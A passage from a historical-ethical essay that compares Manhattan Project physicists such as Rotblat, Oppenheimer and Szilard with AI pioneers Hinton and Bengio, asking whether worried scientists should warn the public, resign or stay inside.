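For Hinton, the answer changes over time. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, thinks the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that nobody, including Hinton, grasped this until much later. If that is right, Hinton was neither reckless nor negligent in the 1980s. By 2015 he expected serious political misuse, so on that subject the charge would be recklessness. He would have to argue, as the physicists did, that the benefits justified the risk. Bengio describes brushing aside his colleagues' warnings, which is close to a textbook case of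 negligence, at least if those warnings deserved a proper look at the time.

Wright also says that neural networks tend to produce abilities that are hard to anticipate. This excuses their early makers. But researchers have now seen several surprises, so anyone who trains a large model today knows there will be more, even though they can't say what these will be.

The two groups therefore differ more in what they could foresee than in what they caused. Discovering the danger late weakens the case for blaming Hinton and Bengio, but it does little to weaken a duty to warn. A drug company that learns of a side effect after selling a drug in good faith for twenty years, for example, still has to tell its customers.

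### Special knowledge

On 30 August 1945, three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, scientists at Los Alamos founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They believed that "by virtue of their special knowledge" they had, in certain spheres, political and social responsibilities "beyond their obligations as individual citizens". This is almost a pure case of creator responsibility, although they based it on their knowledge rather than on their work on the bomb.

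Oppenheimer addressed this association on 2 November, shortly after he resigned as director. He told its members that the issues involved them "more, perhaps than any other group in the world". He asked them to be scrupulous when officials wanted technical information, and to separate what they knew to be true from what they hoped might be true. Near the end, he reminded them that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too", and that their deepest bonds were with their fellow men. So he thought part of their duty came from the humanity they shared with everybody.

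Teller disagreed about what followed from having made the bomb. In July 1945 he wrote to Szilard, who wanted him to sign the petition, that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give the scientists a voice in how to use it. He wrote that this responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who could take it up only if someone made the facts known to them. Teller therefore accepted something very like a duty to inform the public, even though he denied that scientists had a right to decide how the bomb was used.

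He took a similar line in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950. According to Scoop's *I Told You So. You Damned Fools*, he wrote that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use it. In the same article he called on scientists to get back to work, because "hydrogen bombs will not produce themselves". He had also lobbied hard for the bomb before Truman approved it, which makes it difficult to take his modesty about the scientist's role at face value.

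The most thorough case against special duties came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had won the 1946 Nobel Prize. In a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility", he argued that scientific knowledge is so valuable that society should let scientists produce it without artificial limits on their tools or subjects, and should not make them answer for what other people do with the results. He complained that loading scientists with a responsibility they don't want lets the stupid exploit the bright. The tone is hard to like, but part of his argument is sensible, because a physicist who had to guarantee that nobody would ever misuse his findings could publish nothing.

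Oppenheimer had moved some way towards this position by the end of 1947. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, the lecture better known for his remark that physicists had known sin, Oppenheimer (1948) said he would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the consequences of their work, but thought this would always be ineffective. He thought it amounted to little more than telling the man of learning to be "properly uncomfortable" and, at worst, gave scientists a pretext for meddling in fields they knew nothing about. In his view, their true responsibility was to maintain the integrity of their science and communicate the truths they had found. The *Bulletin* printed the lecture in March 1948, in the same issue as Bridgman's essay.

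In *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, Douglas (2003) argues, in reply to Bridgman, that being a scientist does not cancel the general responsibilities everyone shares. The paper separates these from the responsibilities that come with the role, such as upholding the ethical standards of science. A chemist, for example, has the same duty as a driver not to be reckless. This answers Bridgman's demand for an exemption, but it doesn't establish that scientists have more duties than other people, only that they have the same duties and that their position makes those duties more demanding.

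Douglas (2011), in *Shadows of science and responsibility*, also writes that the more oversight scientists submit to, the less responsibility they bear and the less freedom they have to choose their work. She was discussing synthetic biology, but the principle can also be applied to physicists and AI researchers. A junior physicist at Los Alamos worked under army security on a problem assigned to him, while Hinton in Toronto chose his own problems for decades and published what he liked. The principle has the odd result that Hinton bears more responsibility for his choice of work than the physicist does, even though Hinton was much further from any weapon. It does not excuse the physicist entirely, because he chose to join.

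If special knowledge creates a duty to speak, the case for that duty is stronger for the physicists than for the AI pioneers. In autumn 1945 the physicists knew things that hardly anyone else did. The government had published an outline of the science in August, but most physicists outside the Manhattan Project couldn't judge how soon another country might build a bomb, or how much more powerful the next ones could be. If the project's scientists kept quiet, the public would hear only from officials.

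Hinton and Bengio are in a different position because textbooks explain the methods they invented, and a very large number of people can now train a neural network. The secrets are inside the frontier AI companies, and Hinton has not worked at one since 2023. If private knowledge creates the duty to warn, that duty falls more heavily on a little-known safety researcher at OpenAI than on either of them.

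Some philosophers would rather assign the duty to groups than to individuals. Politi (2024) argues in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* that individual scientists may get no guidance on how to rank their duties to knowledge and to society, and that groups can reconcile the two by letting different members take on different duties. The Association of Los Alamos Scientists worked a little like this, since its members could speak publicly as a group while most of them went on doing physics. Hinton mostly speaks for himself, so he has to be both the expert and the campaigner.

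### Public standing

Hinton's stated reason for speaking is his reputation, rather than guilt or secret knowledge. In the 2026 documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, he tells the filmmakers that he feels a duty because his reputation makes him a spokesman and he must put all of it into this cause. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports the remark in Romanian.

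This argument is modest and fairly good. If people listen to you and you believe they are in danger, you lose little by telling them and could help them a lot. The argument would apply equally to a famous footballer who happened to be right about AI. It doesn't depend on Hinton having caused anything, so the replaceability argument can't weaken it.

Fame is partly luck, however. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer* points out that the physicists' place in history was not assured in 1945, and that people might have remembered the bomb mainly as Truman's. Early newspaper coverage helped make the scientists the heroes of the story.

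In May 1948, *Scientists in Public Affairs*, in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, described the complaint of some people who resented atomic scientists for "pulling rank" by implying that their part in the experiments gave their views on society extraordinary authority. A critic quoted in Physics Today in the 1950s reminded scientists that "however accurate their scientific facts", their moral judgments might be wrong.

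The atomic scientists' record is mixed evidence that inventors can forecast the effects of their inventions. The physicists did well on a question that was largely about physics and engineering. Many of them expected a Soviet atomic bomb within about five years, while General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought it might take twenty. It took four years. They did worse on politics. Oppenheimer told his audience in November 1945 that the only end to aim for was a united world without war, and many of his colleagues thought the alternative was catastrophe. More than eighty years later the world is not united, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, though that may be because we were lucky rather than because they were wrong.

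Hinton's record is mixed too. He was right about neural networks for decades when most of his field was wrong, but he expected success to take far longer than it did. In 2016 he made the opposite mistake, predicting that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years. Stellar Moments, a website that summarises interviews, quotes him as saying he was off by a factor of two, or maybe three.

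Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best reason to doubt that fame indicates foresight. Wright describes him as roughly Hinton's equal in stature, with opposite views. LeCun thinks researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises. If a Turing Award were good evidence of foresight, we would have to believe both men. Bengio agrees with Hinton, but three people are a small sample, and Hinton and Bengio may have influenced each other.

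Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, goes further. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026) reported him as saying that all of Hinton's predictions have proved wrong, and that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction is not scientific just because a scientist made it. Huang has an obvious interest because he sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, but that doesn't make him wrong about the number. Hinton answered that he is describing a risk, not predicting an event. He said that people don't get on a bus if they are told it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

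That answers the complaint about failed predictions, since a bus that arrives safely doesn't prove the risk was zero. But somebody still has to explain why the chance is 10 per cent and not a thousandth of that, and Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't help with this. His knowledge of neural networks helps somewhat, because he can explain why nobody can yet look inside a large model and check what it will do. That is a good reason to want models inspected before people use them, even if he can't put a figure on the risk.

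## Should a worried scientist leave or stay inside?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can inspect a new model before its release, so most of the people who could spot a dangerous one in time work for the company that made it. An employee who thinks the work is reckless can resign and say so, or stay and try to make it less reckless. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had much the same choice. Rotblat is famous for leaving, while Oppenheimer stayed close to the government and tried to influence its policy.

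### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat began to worry about a German bomb in early 1939, while he was still in Poland. The fear grew after he moved to Liverpool later that year to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In August he went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should do research on such a weapon. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said that he himself would not work on it. Rotblat described this to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. He returned to England days before Germany invaded Poland, and the speed of the German victory persuaded him to do the research. That autumn he took his argument about deterring Hitler to Chadwick.

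In 1943 the British team left for America. The agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill let only British subjects take part, and Rotblat refused to become one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he thought he had a duty to go home after the war and rebuild Polish science. Groves made an exception for him, and he reached Los Alamos in January 1944.

Rotblat's reason for being there weakened over the next ten months. He saw at once how much effort the bomb required of the Americans, and he doubted that Germany could match it while fighting a war. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he writes that Groves remarked in March, over dinner at the Chadwicks', that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was helping to betray them.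 The Danish physicist Niels Bohr used to come to his room in the mornings for the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. In October, Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

The security officers had a different explanation for his request. They showed Chadwick a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months. He had been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe, which broke a security rule, but he said he was helping her in a time of distress and that Chadwick knew about it. The agents had also invented conversations, but because they had given them dates, Rotblat could show that he had been somewhere else. The intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless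 but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. On the way, a box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train between Washington and New York.

The ban explains why he said nothing during the war, but he kept quiet in public for another forty years. He told Sherwin he had not wanted to talk about it. He wrote the 1985 essay only because John Holdren, who was on the *Bulletin*'s editorial board, agreed to do him a favour on the condition that he write it.

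### Doubts about his account

Rotblat (1985) warned at the start of *Leaving the bomb project* that he had left out personal matters and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". His biographer Andrew Brown thinks they mattered a great deal. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. Late in 1944, French scientists from the project's Canadian branch wanted to go to Paris to see their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This caused a row between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing the non-British members of the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

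Brown's version is hard to reconcile with what Rotblat told Sherwin, that Chadwick disliked the idea of his leaving and warned of unpleasantness with the Americans. Both could be partly true if Rotblat wanted to go and Chadwick later found his departure convenient. The cover story may also have been truer than Rotblat made it sound. He had heard nothing of his family for years, and according to the Nuclear Museum, he did not learn until March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered his wife at Belzec.

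The date is another difficulty. Sherwin was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos knew in October 1944 that there was no German bomb, because the American mission that searched captured laboratories didn't find proof until late November. Rotblat insisted on October. He may well be right, since British intelligence had doubted for some time that the German programme amounted to much, and Chadwick tended to hear such news early.

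Groves's remark is harder to check. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, commented under Wellerstein's post that Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, so the dinner could have taken place. But in Rotblat's 1985 account Groves spoke of "the real purpose", while in his 1989 account it was only one of the purposes. Rotblat also stayed for about eight months after hearing the remark. Either version is believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

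*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Brown also points out that for some years after the war Rotblat kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein does not think this casts doubt on Rotblat's convictions, and it probably shouldn't. But family and diplomacy also seem to have had a good deal to do with his resignation, the best-known resignation on principle in the history of science.

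Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop the bomb, and he had not expected it to. He had been measuring the gamma rays that fission gives off, and the first test took place less than seven months after he sailed. The CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue when Germany was close to defeat. Rotblat had wondered about this too. The reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity, because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right and meant to join the debate after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought the people who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

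Leaving the bomb project did give Rotblat moral standing, but not until much later. He moved into medical physics, studied fallout and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He was well known for this work long before 1985, when he published his reasons for leaving. After that, people could also point to his refusal to stay on the project. In *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat for *Science*, Holdren ranked him among the twentieth century's towering figures on the social responsibilities of scientists, then turned straight to his departure. The Nobel committee, which gave him half of the 1995 Peace Prize, cited only his work on disarmament.

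### Oppenheimer stays

Towards the end of the war, Robert Wilson, a physicist who led one of the Los Alamos divisions, called a meeting to discuss whether the scientists there should continue working on the bomb. By Wilson's later account, Oppenheimer came and argued that they should, because the countries about to found the United Nations would otherwise plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed.

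In June 1945 Oppenheimer had a chance to use his position. A group at the Metallurgical Laboratory under James Franck had urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. Oppenheimer was one of four physicists advising the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war had set up to consider such questions. On 16 June he signed their reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), on behalf of all four. They wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it.

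They ended by disclaiming any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power, though they had just given advice on a political and military problem. According to the official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June about using the bomb. The committee followed much less of their advice about informing other countries. In July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

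After the war Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report on international control, and from 1947 he chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission asked them whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met for two days and questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officials before writing their answer.

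The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop it. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Its designers could make it larger still by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and nobody could use such a weapon against a military target alone. Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Both groups argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

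In the same report, the committee asked for faster work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and for studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium. A campaigner outside the government would have found it hard to sign a report that made those requests.

Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. After the government declassified the committee's report, the former weapons designer York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee seemed to have been basically correct. By that judgment Oppenheimer advised well, but his case is weak support for staying inside, because officials accepted his advice when it matched what they were already preparing to do and rejected it when he asked them to hold back. Two decisions are not many to judge by, though, and we don't know what would have happened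 if he had argued for a demonstration in 1945.

Oppenheimer also lost his place as an insider. Army security officers had not wanted him at Los Alamos because of his Communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves overruled them, calling him "absolutely essential to the project", as The New York Review of Books recounts. In November 1946, after the bombs had been built, Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubts because the project needed their knowledge, and that he now saw no reason to keep them. Wellerstein thinks Groves did not mean Oppenheimer, but the letter came up at Oppenheimer's hearing.

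Oppenheimer's security hearing took place in spring 1954 and lasted almost four weeks. A three-man board asked him about old friendships and, at length, about the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission voted to revoke his security clearance. It found "fundamental defects" in his character but did not accuse him of disloyalty or mishandling secrets, according to the Prince George Citizen. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as one of those supposed defects.

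In December 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the Commission had violated its own regulations. In the order itself, she blamed the Commission leaders' wish to discredit him in public debates about nuclear weapons.

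### Hinton, Bengio and Coxon

Hinton's exit from Google in 2023 was much gentler than Rotblat's from Los Alamos. Hinton was seventy-five and had been thinking of retiring. On the day the news broke, he posted that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He told the *New York Times* that the company had been a proper steward of the technology until the year before, and that competition with Microsoft was now hard to stop. In a 2025 interview, he said that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but that people who work for a big company censor themselves.

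So he left in order to speak, not to avoid taking part in something he thought wrong. That is a good reason to leave only if employees can't speak frankly.

Bengio has spent his career at a university, so he has had no such post to give up. He co-founded a start-up, Element AI, but it was not a frontier AI company. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, he told researchers at the frontier companies that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave. He said he was not judging those who stay, and he granted that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

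Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that will not deceive people and will follow their safety instructions. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it, and that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". Recruiting doesn't make him wrong, and he would presumably answer that he founded LawZero because he already believed all this.

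His letter quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation had made headlines a month earlier. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked to make models more capable through pretraining, the first big stage of building a language model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a post in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". He said he had at first meant only to leave, because he couldn't be part of it any more.

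EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* reports that Coxon ended by asking researchers still inside whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He did not ask them all to resign, and they can call for different conditions without doing so.

### The case for staying

Two people who lead safety work at Anthropic answered Coxon in public, and neither told him he was exaggerating. Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues do believe AI could kill everyone, and that he personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He said that current models do not pose that threat and that Anthropic is "trying its best", but admitted that the company has no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and is "not clearly on track" to get one. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported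 that Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, called Coxon's thread "very worth reading".

Hubinger and Marks could say these things as employees, which weakens Hinton's reason for leaving. His reason still holds in part, because when employees censor themselves, nobody else sees what they left out.

The best argument for staying assumes that the companies will train the next model whether or not a particular safety researcher works there. Somebody has to examine that model before its release, and only employees can see how the company trained it, rerun the tests that went badly and argue with the executives about the launch. If all the frightened researchers leave, people who aren't frightened will do this work. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic apply a similar argument to the whole company, because they think nobody else will act responsibly and so they had better do it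 themselves.

The effect of resignations depends heavily on who resigns. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety and 950 on making the models more capable. If ten capability researchers resign, the company loses about 1 per cent of its capability work. If ten safety researchers resign, it loses 20 per cent of its safety work. On these invented figures, Coxon's departure was at worst harmless. But Bengio is appealing to people who put safety first, many of whom are likely to be among the 50.

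Bengio could reply that the ten would continue their safety work elsewhere. That is a fair answer if they can do it well without seeing the newest models. LawZero is a bet that they can, at least for designing a safer kind of system. It seems much less likely that they could find out what is wrong with a model that a company plans to release next month.

Testing from the inside sometimes gets results. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Oppenheimer's committee had no comparable success against the hydrogen bomb. However, OpenAI made the decision itself and could have decided otherwise.

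The weak point in the argument is the company's claim to be the responsible one. Bengio writes that each American company says it is the only one that will use the technology morally, and they can't all be right. A worried employee who relies on this claim also has no set point at which to leave. Rotblat at least had a test, which was whether Germany was building a bomb. A safety researcher who stays could similarly decide in advance to resign if, say, her company releases a model over her team's written objection. Otherwise, she will probably find a reason to stay each time.

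### What it cost them

The US government punished Rotblat and Oppenheimer in ways that no AI company could. Besides the file and the months of surveillance, Rotblat faced a spying accusation that kept him from re-entering the United States until 1964, according to the Nuclear Museum. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's telephone calls, including those with his lawyers about the hearing. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but without a clearance he could no longer advise the government on secret matters, which had been his reason for staying inside.

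Coxon's losses were financial. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have owned the shares Anthropic had promised him. He also gave up a salary and inside knowledge of what the company builds next. A 27-year-old mathematician with his experience is unlikely to struggle for money, but few people give up shares like those to publish a social media post.

The sacrifice helped Coxon answer sceptics, who often say that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He could reply that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Axios counted more than 115 million views of his post within a day or so. Rotblat made a sacrifice too, but his cover story hid it, so it could not persuade anyone in 1944. Hinton gave up the least of the three who left, since he was near retirement and had already sold his company to Google.

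### Why the work went on

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and Rotblat was one physicist among many who could finish the work without him. The frontier AI companies are smaller, but there are several of them. If enough people left one company to slow it down, its competitors would gain ground and could hire some of those who stayed in the industry.

Another reason few people leave is that each believes leaving alone would change nothing. Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part safely. Each person may be right about their own departure, but if they all reason this way, nobody finds out what would happen if a hundred of them left together.

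Secrecy was also a problem at Los Alamos. Norris writes that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news that Germany had no bomb, to keep the scientists working, and the intelligence chief kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing why he had left. Wilson, who had called the meeting about whether to continue, said decades later that he would like to think he would have stopped when Germany was defeated and walked away. He stayed, and as he remembered it, people there weren't thinking about leaving.

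## What difference did Hiroshima make to the physicists' warnings?

Several of the physicists who warned the public after August 1945 had already tried to warn colleagues and officials in private. Their views changed little between the two attempts, so the earlier one shows roughly how much influence their arguments could have before an atomic bomb had destroyed a city.

### Keeping fission quiet, 1939–40

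Szilard's first plan, which he suggested in 1935 to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, was for nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another. He didn't expect much success, because he thought most people would consider it too early to act until it was too late. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected from his patents that he was after money.

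In January 1939, when news of fission reached New York, Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet about their work on it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi to explain himself. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent when Rabi pressed him. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

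On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. Germany had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America,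 Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support. Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that the secret could be kept.

Joliot-Curie's group refused, for reasons that were mostly sensible:

- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power stations would come much sooner. They needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for that work.
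- Joliot-Curie believed in open science on principle.
- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
- They expected that papers passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

The French were also annoyed by an American press release that wrongly made it look as if the Washington group had made their discovery first. Szilard cabled that the Washington result was different and harmless, but the French replied that they would publish.

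Their next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard had needed only one more laboratory to secure an agreement to withhold such results.

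Szilard spent part of the summer of 1939 on the Einstein letter, but the resulting committee left secrecy to the physicists. They were better at keeping results secret in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement and Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist George Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon badly, ruled it out and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians are less sure, because the cost of making carbon pure enough may also have deterred the Germans.

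In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee had stopped American publication of anything sensitive, without any help from the government. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. Germany was then overrunning France, which seems to have done more to change physicists' minds than anything Szilard had said. But Breit also had a post at the National Academy of Sciences, and was in a better position to organise people than Szilard, a refugee without a job.

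Katja Grace studied what Szilard's efforts achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of AI, published her study because people cited Szilard as someone who had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), he got many sensitive results withheld and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. This may not have mattered much, since the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI adds that nobody had independently checked these conclusions, but they fit Weart's account, in which Szilard persuaded hardly anyone in 1939 and rather more people once the war was going badly.

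### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory were trying to influence their own government. Rabinowitch drafted the report of a seven-man committee that was chaired by James Franck and included Szilard. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Foreign scientists already knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was almost certain to have uranium. Having the most bombs would not make Americans safe either, because an enemy who felt outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The committee calculated that within ten years an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy all the industry and most of the people in 500 square miles. The remaining options were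 an international agreement with real inspections or, failing that, scattering America's cities and factories across the country.

From this the committee concluded that a surprise attack on Japan was unwise, whatever the chances of an agreement. If the chances were good, the attack would destroy the trust an agreement needed, and it would be better to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the chances were poor, even a demonstration would be a mistake, because an arms race would begin as soon as anyone saw the bomb work, and the United States should delay that while it increased its lead.

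The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was about right. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the report prescient. The forecast of an arms race was, but the claim that a surprise attack would spoil the chances of an agreement is much harder to check. Soviet spies had told Moscow about the bomb long before Hiroshima, so the project's secrecy had already given Stalin a reason for distrust.

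Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Chicago scientists, sent a covering note objecting to the report. He warned that without military use of the bomb, the war might last longer and kill more people, and the world might not be impressed enough to make the sacrifices that lasting security required. Four days later Compton, Oppenheimer and the two other scientific advisers rejected the idea of a demonstration.

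Compton's second objection is uncomfortable for anyone who warns about a danger in advance. Teller made a similar point in his July letter to Szilard. He hoped the facts would convince everybody that the next war would be fatal, and thought that for this purpose "actual combat-use might even be the best thing". So some physicists believed even before Hiroshima that people would not take the bomb seriously until it had been used in war.

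### Szilard's petition

Szilard decided to petition President Truman. The first version of his petition, reproduced on atomicarchive.com as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at other sites that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have far less excuse for silence. The same day, Groves wrote to Lindemann in the hope of finding something to use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

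Szilard then softened the text to win more support, and on 17 July he and 69 others at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed the final version. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, warned of "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The signers made two requests:

- that the United States not use atomic bombs in this war unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender
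- that if this happened, Truman himself decide whether to use the bombs, in the light of the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved"

Truman could have met both of the petition's conditions and still dropped the bomb, though people often remember it as a petition against dropping the bomb at all. He arguably came close to meeting the first condition without knowing about the petition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government dismissed them. The petition's signers might well have called those terms too vague, because they did not mention the atomic bomb or specify what would happen to the emperor.

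Not everyone in Chicago agreed with the signers. In a poll of 150 of the laboratory's scientists that July, 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. Nobody had defined the phrase, so the target could have been anything from an empty bay to a city. People were also concerned at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where Gest signed. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he recalls meetings there about how the bombs might be used.

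Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves kept it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July.

Secrecy certainly defeated the petition, but it doesn't explain every failure. Other warnings reached powerful people, who disagreed with them. Bohr met Churchill in 1944 to talk about avoiding an arms race, and the meeting went badly. In May 1945 Szilard made his case in person to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and failed to persuade him.

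### What changed in August

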